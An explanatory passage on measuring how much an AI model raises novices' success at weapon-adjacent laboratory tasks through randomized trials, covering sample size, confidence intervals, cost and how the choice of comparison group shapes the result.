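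The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomized trial, as in medicine. Suppose researchers give 80 beginners a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Half may use an AI model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Twelve of the 40 people with the model succeed (30%), compared with six of the 40 without it (15%). The model appears to double the success rate, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points, so the trial cannot rule out that the model made no difference.

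With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to between about 9 and 21 points. But a trial with 800 people is expensive and may take months, by which time the company may have replaced the model. A second body would also find the trial much harder to repeat than a set of questions that takes an afternoon to run. An evaluator might have to use quick tests for each new model and hold a full trial only when those tests suggest a large improvement.

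The result also depends on which tools the comparison group may use. If the group has only a search engine, the trial measures everything that AI adds, but if it can also use last year's models, the trial measures only what the new model adds. Under the second comparison, a series of models could all pass because each was only slightly more helpful than the last, while the total help available to a would-be attacker kept growing. A company will usually prefer that comparison, so evaluators need to set both the threshold and the comparison group's tools before the trial.
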